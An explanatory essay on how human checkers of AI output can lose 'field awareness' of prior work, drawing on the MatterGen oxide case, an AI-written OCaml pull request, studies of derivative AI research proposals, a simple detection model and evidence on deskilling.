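# Loss of field awareness as a hidden failure of human oversight of AI

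## What field awareness is and how human overseers use it

Field awareness is knowing enough about existing work in a field to notice when new work repeats, copies or contradicts it. People who check AI output rely on it to judge whether a result is new, whether earlier work should be credited and whether the result fits established findings. People who hand their work to AI may come to know less about their field, and this loss may stay hidden because output that repeats earlier work can be correct in every other respect.

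One example comes from materials science. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) presented MatterGen, a Microsoft model that proposes crystal structures with properties the user specifies. As a proof of concept, they used it to generate candidate materials that resist compression. They tried to make four of these and succeeded with one, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr2O6, whose measured resistance came within 20% of the target. *Nature* published the work after peer review, and Microsoft describes the material as novel on its *MatterGen* page.

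Chemists had reported a nearly identical oxide in 1971 and solved its structure in 1972. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, showed that if one rotates the older structure by 90 degrees, the atoms of the two coincide within measurement error. The 1972 compound has tantalum and chromium in equal parts, while MatterGen's design has one part to two, and Juelsholt grants that nobody had reported that exact ratio. But chemists already knew that the two metals mix over a continuous range in this structure, so a new ratio is one more point on a known line. When Juelsholt refitted the team's own X-ray data, the sample came out at 0.43 parts tantalum to 0.57 chromium, closer to the old compound than to the design. (The refit could be off too, Juelsholt concedes, since the team did not describe its instrument.)

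In the first round of the *Peer Review File* (2025), one of the paper's referees objected that absence from a database is "certainly not enough" to make a material novel. The team responded with a better matching algorithm and a larger reference set, and added the laboratory synthesis. A fourth referee then went through the attempted compounds one by one, questioned the charge tantalum would have to carry in TaCr2O6, and recalled a 1978 paper in which chemists had made a closely related compound with molybdenum in place of tantalum. This referee clearly knew the related chemistry, yet none of the reports mentions the tantalum–chromium oxide of 1972.

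### What the knowledge consists of

"Field awareness" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. The nearest named idea is probably "metaknowledge", which *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), a paper on AI agents in social science, takes from Evans and Foster. Metaknowledge is knowledge about the structure of scientific knowledge, including the beliefs and strategies built into research practice. Field awareness is more basic and mostly consists of knowing that particular things exist.

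Field awareness covers known works, standard methods, past failures, and who is working on what. *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!*, a November 2025 discussion among users of the programming language OCaml, includes examples of all four. One user announced a plan to have an AI system add debugging information to the OCaml compiler in a standard format called DWARF, which lets a debugger connect machine code to the source. Another asked why the plan used version 4 of the format rather than version 5. Somebody linked a 2016 pull request (a code change submitted for review before merging) that had attempted the same thing in version 4. The maintainers had reportedly rejected it, partly over a crash in Apple's linker. Then a contributor listed three code bases where people were already building version 5 support, and suggested helping them instead of starting again.

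Reading every paper in a field may not give someone full field awareness, because much of what they need to know is unpublished. *Augmenting Expert Cognition in the Age of Generative AI* (Siu and Fok, 2025) reports that researchers who wrote survey articles in computing felt they needed to know about unpublished research and informal discussions in their community before they could identify gaps or project where a field was going.

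### What it lets a checker catch

Unattributed reuse is output that draws on an identifiable earlier source without crediting it, whether intentionally or not. The OCaml user submitted the debugging work, and in *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)* a contributor remarked that it seemed "largely a copy of the work done in OxCaml", a variant of OCaml from the trading firm Jane Street. The submission also lacked some of the features that OxCaml lacks, which is good evidence of copying because two programmers working independently would seldom leave out the same things. The submitter replied that an AI attribution analysis had found substantial differences, but this relied on the same kind of tool that wrote the code to judge where the code came from.

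In design, Driessen (2026) describes learning from readers that Microsoft's training site had an uncredited, apparently AI-generated copy of his 2010 diagram of a software branching model. PC Gamer reported that Microsoft removed the copy after he objected. In science, experts looked for plagiarism in research documents written by language models for *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025). They found significant levels of it, including in some documents that had already passed several layers of filtering and expert review.

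Reinvention means unknowingly producing something that already exists. The tantalum–chromium oxide was a reinvention for the humans involved, whatever the model drew on to produce it. A smaller example is the OCaml user's earlier project, which added command history and tab completion to the language's debugger. A long-standing utility called rlwrap already supplies command history to programs that lack it. A built-in version may still be worth having, but that decision should take rlwrap into account. In product design, the equivalent would be designing a bracket that a supplier already lists in its catalogue.

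Field awareness also lets overseers catch errors that contradict known results. The Materials Project, a database on which MatterGen trained, lists one tantalum-rich oxide as an experimentally verified crystal of the rutile type. The entry looks orderly by itself, but Juelsholt recognised it as a mistake because earlier work had shown that the rutile structure distorts once tantalum exceeds about 65% of the metal. Similarly, the garbled version of Driessen's diagram had arrows pointing the wrong way. A developer who knows the branching model would see the error at once, but a beginner might well learn the model incorrectly from it. Anyone who remembers the 2016 linker crash knows to test code for it.

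### What it is not

Field awareness is separate from skill at the task. The people who recognised Driessen's diagram did not need to be able to draw one, and the MatterGen team could make and measure an oxide without connecting it to the 1972 compound. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, argue that practitioners increasingly supervise work they could not do themselves, and that they need "discernment", the ability to tell good work from passable and excellent from good. Discernment in this sense concerns quality, so a person with plenty of it can correctly judge a piece of work to be excellent without recognising it as a copy. Losing skill is also a well-documented danger, as *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM sets out, but skill and field awareness need not decline together.

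Understanding the piece under review is harder to separate from field awareness, because it feels much like knowing where the piece stands. The OCaml submitter wrote of being able to "follow, understand and reason about" the implementation. Even if that was true, a contributor who knew OxCaml's code saw something the submitter either did not see or did not mention. The submitter knew that OxCaml existed and had wanted to use it, but may not have known its source code well enough to recognise it elsewhere. Conversely, a maintainer can recognise a familiar design from its outline and its gaps before working out how the new code runs.

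Automation bias is a failure to use knowledge one already has. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output even against contradictory information. A maintainer who knows OxCaml thoroughly but approves the pull request because the tests pass would show automation bias with field awareness intact. The submitter's remark about one of the AI's choices, "I didn't question it" (quoted in stein, 2025), sounds like the same habit. MatterGen's fourth referee illustrates the reverse, having questioned the chemistry of the compound at issue and still not named its predecessor. Warnings to be more vigilant might help the maintainer but would have done little for the referee, who was already vigilant.

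The concept of situation awareness comes from research on pilots and control-room operators. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) gives the standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future. All three concern a system as it runs. An on-call engineer may know which server is failing and why, yet accept an AI-written repair tool without knowing that another team released the same tool years ago. A colleague who knows every such tool but has just joined the shift has field awareness without situation awareness. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's statement *The AI Danger In the Making* treats poor situation awareness, biased decisions and loss of manual skill as separate problems of automation. Missing knowledge of prior work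 should also be treated as a separate problem.

### Oversight, and why correct is not enough

Human oversight means people checking what an AI system produces or does, with the power to correct or reject it. In practice it has several layers, many of them partly automated. For example, MatterGen generated 8,192 candidates for each of four target values. Software filters for novelty, stability and oxygen content cut these to 75, and people chose four of these after expert inspection. Laboratory measurements followed, then review by referees. In software development, the layers are typically automated tests and a colleague reading the pull request. In mathematics, a proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, may do some of the checking.

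Most of these checks compare a piece of work with a specification. A test checks whether a function returns the right answer, and a proof checker determines whether a theorem follows from its axioms. Neither uses information about the rest of the field, so neither can establish novelty, which depends on everything that came before. A proof checker will accept a theorem proved in 1950 as readily as a new one, and copied code tends to do well on tests because the original worked. Credit also depends on history. If two programmers submit identical functions and only one copied, only that one owes credit to the source, and no test of the functions can show who copied.

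Antoine Buteau's summary of Lovett's argument distinguishes surface validation from substantive validation. Surface validation catches broken logic and implausible answers. Substantive validation catches domain-specific mistakes in coherent work, and requires independent knowledge of the domain. But as described, even substantive validation looks for mistakes, so it would not catch an error-free copy of existing work.

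Zeni and colleagues automated the novelty check for MatterGen, comparing each proposal with 850,384 ordered structures and 117,652 disordered ones, in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. The check missed the 1972 compound even though it was in the reference data. According to Juelsholt, this happened because computational tools usually model a disordered crystal as an ordered one with a larger repeating unit, and because crystallographers can describe the same crystal with different choices of that unit. Known compounds can then pass as new ones. An automated novelty check is only as reliable as its rule for deciding whether two things are the same, and someone who knows the field has to judge that rule.

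### Bainbridge's argument

The fear that automation undermines the people who supervise it is much older than generative AI. Its classic statement is "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Both jobs require knowledge of the process that operators had gained by running it themselves, and automation takes away that practice. Because the machine handles the routine cases, the operator steps in only for the unusual ones, where competence matters most. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on skills they built up as manual operators, which their successors will not have.

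Recent authors have applied the argument to AI. Great Circle (2026), writing about engineers who keep computer services running, says that engineers who stop troubleshooting by hand soon have an outdated picture of the system and miss discrepancies that recent hands-on work would have made obvious. Their debugging skill declines later. *Doom Researching* (2026) argues that in research, people who let AI decide what is worth knowing lose the ability to tell whether it decided well. Siu and Fok raise a similar concern about novices who delegate searching and screening documents, since people come to understand the material partly through that tedious work.

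The analogy with Bainbridge's plant operator is useful but imperfect. The operator has to master one plant, which changes slowly. A field keeps growing, so a checker who stops following it can fall behind even without forgetting anything. Trouble in a plant also usually sets off an alarm, but no alarm alerts a checker to a duplicated result.

### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that AI output repeats earlier work, that human checkers miss the repetition, and that delegation causes them to miss it.

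The MatterGen case supports the claim about repetition, if one accepts Juelsholt's view of what counts as a new material, and it shows that the team and the referees missed the precedent. But it provides very little evidence about delegation. Nothing in the review file suggests that the referees had handed their reading to an AI system, and they could easily have missed a 1972 paper in a Soviet crystallography journal while doing the reading themselves. The OCaml case is more relevant to delegation, because the submitter wrote none of the code. However, the submitter was not a compiler developer by trade and may never have known OxCaml's internals, so the case may not show a loss of knowledge.

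Delegation could also help overseers notice prior work. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* observes that human readers are limited by what they recall and favour familiar journals, while software can query a library of 20,000 items in seconds. The paper adds that coverage is not comprehension, but coverage helps a lot with the narrow job of noticing that something already exists. To show that delegation causes people to miss prior work, researchers would need to give the same derivative work to people who had delegated and to comparable people who had not, and see who recognised it. They would also need some idea of how often checkers missed prior work before AI.

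## How a reviewer recognises copied or repeated work, and why a miss goes unnoticed

Derivative work mainly reinvents existing work or reuses it without credit. To catch it, a reviewer has to know the source, become suspicious enough to compare the two, and see the match even if the wording has changed. If any of these steps fails, the work passes as new.

### The three steps

A reviewer with field awareness can recognise copied work because they already know the source. A reviewer without it can search, but derivative work often uses different terms from the original, so the search may miss it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), specialists reviewed research proposals, some of them written by a language model. One of the model's proposals was a method for estimating how far to trust a model's answer. It collects several solutions to a problem, asks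 the model how well each pair agrees, and links them in a "resonance graph" whose shape determines the confidence score. One reviewer had not seen, and "couldn't find", earlier work with exactly the same idea. Specialists in a later study scored the proposal as a direct copy of an existing method. The model probably coined the name "resonance graph", which would have made it a poor search term.

A reviewer may also know the source and never think to open it. Reviewers mostly assume that authors did the work they describe, and a careful comparison takes time. Knowledge and suspicion are hard to separate in practice, because familiarity is an obvious reason to suspect a copy.

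Reviewers who compare a submission with earlier work can still be misled by new wording. In Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, a journal editor describes handling more than 20 submissions that turned out to be AI rewrites of published studies. Their structure, methods and even tables closely followed the originals, but the overlap in wording was abnormally low, so text-comparison software would probably have cleared them. The editor found them fairly easy to spot because each copied a single paper, and expects mixtures of several papers to be much harder to detect.

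### A simple model

Let k be the chance that a reviewer knows the source, s the chance that a reviewer who knows it makes the comparison, and r the chance that a reviewer who compares the two sees the match. Then:

chance of a catch = k × s × r

This is only an illustration. Nobody seems to have measured these three values for any group of reviewers, and the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 documents, 24 of them derivative, and never raises a false alarm. With k = 0.6, s = 0.5 and r = 0.7, the chance of catching each derivative document is 0.21, so the reviewer catches about 5 of the 24 and accepts about 95 documents. If k halves to 0.3 and s and r stay the same, the reviewer catches about 2.5 and accepts about 97.5. The number of catches has halved, but the acceptance rate has risen by only 2.5 percentage points.

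An editor watching the rejection rate would be slow to notice the drop. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the editor would need roughly 900 documents from before the change and 900 from after it. Even this estimate assumes that the share of derivative work stays constant. If AI tools doubled the number of derivative documents from 24 to 48 while k halved, the reviewer would still catch about 5, and misses would rise from 19 to 43.

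Adding reviewers helps if one catch is enough to stop a document. If three reviewers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss a derivative document is 0.79³, or about 49%, so together they catch about 51% of such documents. If k is halved, they catch about 28%. But reviewers in one field tend to have similar training and to read the same papers. If all three know exactly the same sources, they differ only in whether they make the comparison and whether they see the match, and their joint chance of catching a derivative document is 0.6 × (1 − 0.65³), or about 44%.

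| Chance of catching a derivative document | k = 0.6 | k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 21% | 10.5% |
| Three reviewers who fail independently | 51% | 28% |
| Three reviewers who know the same sources | 44% | 22% |
| Any number of reviewers who know the same sources | at most 60% | at most 30% |

A shared search tool has a similar effect, because no one who relies on it will find a source missing from its index. Some sources are also known to very few people, which may be why none of MatterGen's referees named the 1972 oxide.

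The model probably understates the damage from lost knowledge, because s and r may well fall along with k. A reviewer who half remembers a paper still counts as knowing it, but is less likely to suspect a copy or to recognise one.

### What experts found when told to look for copying

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi of the Indian Institute of Science tried to find out how much AI-written research is derivative. They asked 13 experts in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, to presume that each document copied something and to look for the source. Gupta and Pruthi compared this to hunting for bugs in code, where people who assume that bugs exist find more of them and others can confirm each one.

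The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them, three on each of 12 topics, using Si and colleagues' idea-writing agent. Twelve experts each judged three, picking the ones closest to their own field from a set of five. The other 14 documents were showcase examples from earlier papers, four by the same agent and ten by The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating whole research projects. An expert often spent more than an hour on one document.

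The experts scored each document from 1 to 5 for its similarity to existing work. A 5 meant that the proposed method mapped one-to-one onto an existing one, and a 4 meant that it borrowed a significant part from earlier works. Only two documents scored a 1, which meant completely novel. Gupta and Pruthi then e-mailed the suspected sources' authors and adjusted the scores based on their replies. Twelve documents (24%) kept a verified score of 4 or 5. The total rises to 18 (36%) with claims that no source author had confirmed. The published version of *All That Glitters is Not Novel* adds that a further 32% partly overlap with earlier work.

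Gupta and Pruthi disclosed during the peer review of *All That Glitters is Not Novel* that source authors were often more lenient than the experts, lowering the experts' score by one point in a third of cases and by two or more in another 22%. This leniency makes the cases they did confirm fairly good evidence, even though people may be quick to see copies of their own work. But the lowered scores also suggest that experts who look for copies often overstate what they find, and the model above leaves out false alarms.

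Gupta and Pruthi also tested automated detectors, and the results come close to measuring the steps of the model separately. They had a language model write 480 proposals, each deliberately copied from one paper. The detectors, which were also language models, recognised about 89% of the copies when given the source paper, and between 51% and 69% when they had to find it themselves. Here r is about 0.89, and s is effectively 1 because the detector always makes the comparison. Dividing the second detection rate by the first puts k between roughly 0.57 and 0.78, so the detectors missed more copies by failing to find the source than by failing to see the match. Turnitin, which universities use to check text for copied passages, and OpenScholar, which answers questions by searching scientific papers, caught none of the copies.

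### What reviewers concluded when asked to rate novelty

Si and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could produce research ideas as good as an expert's. They paid 49 NLP researchers to write one proposal each and had their agent write proposals on the same topics. The agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, discarded the about 95% that were near-duplicates, and ranked the rest. For a third group of proposals, the study's first author picked the best of the AI's ideas by hand.

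Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing which proposals came from the AI. On a scale from 1 to 10 for novelty, the human proposals averaged 4.84 and the AI proposals 5.64, or 5.81 when a human had selected them. The difference remained statistically significant when Si and colleagues averaged the scores by proposal or by reviewer.

Nobody had told these reviewers to suspect copying, but they were not careless. They spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, and in 80 of the reviews they linked to existing papers to explain why a proposal was not new. The three who read the resonance-graph proposal knew the surrounding literature well enough to name related methods, but they all missed the proposal's source and gave it 6 for novelty, which the review form defines as "reasonably novel".

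A rough calculation suggests that undetected copies could account for the AI proposals' higher scores. Suppose that 24% of the AI proposals were derivative, that reviewers gave these the average score of 5.64, and that a reviewer who recognised the source would have given a 2. Correcting the scores would lower the AI average to about 4.8, level with the human proposals. This assumes that the human proposals contained no unrecognised copies, which nobody checked.

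The human baseline may also have been low for other reasons. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their own past ideas. Reviewers' comments also suggest that the human proposals built more visibly on known work. That could have lowered their novelty scores even if the AI proposals drew just as heavily on work the reviewers did not recognise.

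### How far the comparison can be trusted

Suspicion probably contributed to the different verdicts in the two studies, but we can't tell how much because the studies differed in other ways. Gupta and Pruthi's experts spent more time on each document, chose the ones nearest their specialty and looked for sources instead of giving a rating. Most of the documents were different too, since at most four of the 50 had also gone to Si and colleagues' reviewers. Neither study tested whether using AI had reduced what the reviewers knew, so they provide no evidence about delegation.

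The 24% figure is uncertain. With only 50 documents, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 37%, and the documents were not a random sample. Gupta was one of the 13 experts. In exploratory work before the main study, he had read ten of the showcase examples and scored six of them at 4 or higher. The final figure includes all ten, after the source authors' adjustments. If all six kept their scores, the other 40 documents contained only six verified cases, or 15%. Gupta and Pruthi regard 24% as a lower bound because more experts per document would have found more sources. That is plausible, but more experts might also have disputed some of the existing matches.

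A peer reviewer of *All That Glitters is Not Novel* objected that the study had no human-written papers for comparison. As a substitute, Gupta and Pruthi replied with results from a language model that searched peer reviews from four conferences held in 2016 and 2017 for complaints that amounted to plagiarism. Reviewers had made such complaints about between 0.8% and 6.3% of the papers, depending on the conference.

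However, the old reviewers had not been told to presume copying, so their complaints reflect only the derivative work they caught. If they caught it at the invented rate of 21% used above, a 6.3% complaint rate would mean that 30% of the papers were derivative. AI-written research may well repeat earlier work more often than human research does, but this comparison does not show that. A fair test would give the same suspicious experts a mix of human and AI documents without telling them which were which.

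### Where borrowing ends

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. A score of 5 is fairly clear, but a score of 4 covers proposals that combine parts of several earlier works, as much respectable research does. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, point out that even highly novel papers are seldom novel in every contribution. They collected 160 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, for which a reviewer had said that an earlier paper already established one of the contributions. ICLR still accepted 62 of them.

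Sakana AI responded to criticism of its system by arguing that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors. That may be true, but the company thereby concedes that the overlaps exist. Its response addresses the charge of misconduct more than the finding that the work was derivative.

Intent is the other disputed point. One of the peer reviewers wrote that it may be acceptable for a person to forget or reinvent earlier work, but not to steal it. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) drops the requirement of intent and uses "automated plagiarism" for misattribution that comes from how the models generate text. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) presents a commentary in which verbatim copying is now a lesser worry and uncredited reuse of ideas is the lasting one. For human oversight,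 intent matters less than whether the reviewer could have told that the work was not new, because passing an innocent reinvention as new is as much a miss as passing a theft.

### Newer models

Both studies used language models from 2024, which are now well behind the best. Nobody seems to have repeated the expert search with models from 2025 or 2026, so the current rate of derivative work could be lower or higher. Better models may search the literature more thoroughly before proposing anything, or they may reword borrowed ideas in ways that make them harder to recognise.

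Several later papers build on these studies without repeating them. *Evolving and Executing Research Plans via Double-Loop Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) uses Gupta and Pruthi's 12 topics to benchmark a new research agent, which wrote ten papers on each. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) models its expert evaluation on that of Si and colleagues. Liu and colleagues came closest to an update, but they tested automated checks running on a 2026 model rather than human reviewers. Most of the checks caught disguised copies when the source was in the reference set, though many still rejected the same proposals after the source was removed from the set.

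### Why nobody hears about a miss

A reviewer who misses a copy writes the same favourable report as one who correctly passes an original. Copied work usually functions, so no later breakdown exposes the mistake. It comes to light only if someone who knows the source happens to see the copy, as Driessen's readers did with his diagram. That person will usually complain to the publisher, and an anonymous reviewer may never find out. People get better at a judgement by learning when they were wrong, but reviewers seldom learn when they were wrong about novelty. An audit, such as the one of AI solutions to the Erdős problems in mathematics, can supply this feedback, but someone has to do the searching that the original reviewers did not.

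Even carrying out a copied idea may not reveal that it was copied. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned human and AI ideas, and each spent more than 100 hours on the work. When other experts reviewed the results, the human ideas scored higher than the AI ideas on many measures. Carrying out the ideas thus revealed weaknesses that readers of the proposals had missed. But a method copied from a successful paper could do well in such a test.

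Reviewers also get no warning from their own impression of the work, which may even mislead them. People judge novelty by comparing a piece of work with the closest earlier work they know. If a reviewer has forgotten or never learned some earlier work, the closest match they know may be less similar to the new piece, and cannot be more similar. Other things being equal, a reviewer who knows less will therefore rate derivative work as more novel.

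The reviews that Si and colleagues published include a likely example. One reviewer, who was "not aware of papers that have used this exact prompting strategy", gave a 5 for novelty to a proposal on translating into languages with little training data. Another reviewer gave it a 1 and linked to existing papers on the subject. They may also have disagreed about how similar two methods must be to count as the same, but the lower score came from the reviewer who could name the earlier work.

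Disagreement like this does not alert anyone, because reviewers disagree so often. Si and colleagues repeatedly split the reviewers into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the same proposals as best and worst. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A reviewer who recognises a source can therefore look like just another harsh reviewer. If two reviewers give scores of 5 and 1, an editor who sees only the average of 3 cannot tell that one of them had found earlier papers on the same idea.

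## What people stop learning, forget or fail to update when AI does the work

A reviewer may not know the source of a copied piece of work because they never came across it, forgot it, stopped following the field before it appeared, or are checking work in a field that was never theirs. Delegating work to AI can plausibly lead to all four situations, and each one lowers k, the chance in the model above that a reviewer knows the source. Most of the evidence comes from studies of programmers, doctors and people looking things up online, and almost all of it concerns skill or understanding.

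### Knowledge never acquired

People pick up a lot of field awareness by accident. A programmer who needs a library for handling dates might search the web, find five candidates, read a forum thread on why one is unreliable, and choose another. The programmer now knows that the other four exist. When an AI system writes the code, it typically picks the library itself, and the programmer sees none of the alternatives. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes a similar trade-off in students' web searches. Choosing keywords and comparing pages takes effort but exposes students to diverse information, and they may see less of it when they get a ready-made answer.

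Colleagues pass on this kind of knowledge too. In 12 of the 13 accounts from junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), developers no longer ask senior colleagues which library to choose because AI already answers that question. The developers still ask them about project conventions, business rules and architecture. But a senior colleague asked about libraries may well mention that the team tried one two years ago and dropped it, and a junior who never asks will not hear this.

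In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how much programmers learn about a new tool when AI helps them use it. The study came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group could use an AI assistant capable of producing the correct code at any time, and the other had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

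Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, while the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors while working, including some involving the concepts on the quiz, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing these errors taught them to debug.

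Scores within the AI group varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Style of use | People | Average quiz score | Minutes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then delegated everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI debug or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
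| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use AI, so the high scorers may have been more curious or more able. The seven people who asked only about concepts delegated very little and scored about as well as the group without AI. So only five people provide evidence that someone can have AI write the code and still learn the library.

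The quiz tested skill and understanding, with questions on debugging, reading code and concepts. These categories don't cover which other libraries do the same job as Trio. Shen and Tamkin had also chosen Trio for the participants, so even those who coded by hand had no reason to compare it with other libraries.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, came closer to testing awareness of what exists. They had 54 computer science students build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe. Some students used an agent that edited their files directly. The rest used a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it. Half tested recall, for example by asking which functions, page elements and style rules the code contained.

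The agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower overall, and the recall questions contributed to the gap. Not knowing which functions are in one's own project is a very small-scale loss of field awareness, because a person who doesn't know a function exists may let the AI write it again. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file did better than those who let them through automatically, but they had also scored higher on an earlier background quiz, and they still scored below the chatbot users' average.

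In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 participants each write one short piece of Java code by hand and another with a language model. For a third piece, participants read only the task description. Oertel and colleagues then planted errors in all three. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in their handwritten code, 80% in the code they had produced with the model, and 66.9% in the code they had never seen. The drop from handwritten to model-assisted code was about 40% of the drop from handwritten to unseen code. The same comparison using adjusted estimates of time per error gives a smaller figure, about 17%.

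Participants also said that they had found 59% of the errors they caught in handwritten code by remembering the original code, compared with 34% of those they caught in AI-assisted code. A reviewer who recognises a copy relies on this sort of memory, although the participants were remembering code they had worked on earlier in the same session.

Some experiments find no loss of comprehension. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application, first without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and then with it. Some of the questions they answered afterwards were about neighbouring code, such as which files a change would affect or which function to inspect for a given bug. Copilot improved performance on the tasks, but comprehension scores did not change significantly (p = 0.59).

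However, a study of 15 people could reliably detect only a large effect. The students had also spent an extra half hour in the same code base by the second test, and any improvement from that practice could have hidden a loss from using Copilot. In their review of earlier research, Oertel and colleagues mention another experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension.

People who offload work may remember more of it if they expect to need the knowledge later. Oertel and colleagues describe experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who offloaded part of a task did worse on a surprise memory test. The harm nearly vanished when participants knew the test was coming. Shen and Tamkin announced their quiz and still found a gap, perhaps because they also encouraged people to work as quickly as possible. Reviewers are more like the people who faced a surprise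 test, because they cannot know in advance which earlier paper will matter.

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, argue that people gain shallower knowledge of a topic from a language model's summary than from web search, even when the core facts are the same, because searchers have to find and combine the sources themselves. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. In some of them, participants also wrote advice for a friend based on what they had learned. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 evaluators who did not know where the advice came from found it less helpful, informative and trustworthy when it was based on AI summaries.

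In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad writes that people did not dig deeper even when the summary came with links. This may be the most relevant result for field awareness, because the links were the prior work. But the main outcomes were how much people felt they had learned and the quality of their advice, so we can't tell from the experiments which sources anyone could name later. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* adds that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People with a stake in the topic might have followed more links.

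AI help may also make people less willing to keep looking. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Participants who had used AI performed worse and gave up more often once they had to work without it. If the same happens in a literature search, people will stop after fewer sources.

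### Knowledge that fades without use

A maintainer who writes code by hand has to keep remembering what the code base already contains, and a researcher who drafts a survey of earlier work has to recall who did what. This regular recall keeps the knowledge fresh. People who delegate these tasks to AI may fail to think of the existing code or earlier research a year later, even if they once knew it well.

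The nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, which was active on some days and off on others. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

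Each of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the adenoma detection rate, but more of them were men, in whom doctors find adenomas more often. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that comparing one three-month period with the next cannot rule out seasonal variation or other trends.

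Two other studies found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the adjusted difference was close to zero, and three of them performed no more than 25 examinations in the last phase.

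*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 patients at one Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Adenoma detection in the examinations without AI did not decline from 2021 to 2023.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a real loss, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, not much smaller than the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The evidence for fading in colonoscopy is mixed so far.

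It is also unclear whether a drop like the Polish one involves lost knowledge. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have searched the screen less attentively, though *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* notes that nobody yet knows whether focus or gaze explains the drop.

Field awareness could fade faster than this skill, because the doctors kept examining patients throughout, whereas a researcher who delegates reading may not think about a particular paper for years. But people usually recognise things more easily than they recall them, so a reviewer who could no longer name an old method might still recognise it in a new proposal.

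### Knowledge that goes out of date

Programmers who look up documentation see notices about new releases and functions that developers plan to remove. Researchers who search for one paper see this year's papers next to it. This keeps them up to date without deliberate effort, but people who delegate the search to AI miss this information. A checker who last learned about the DWARF debugging format before version 5 came out would have had no reason to question the OCaml user's choice of version 4.

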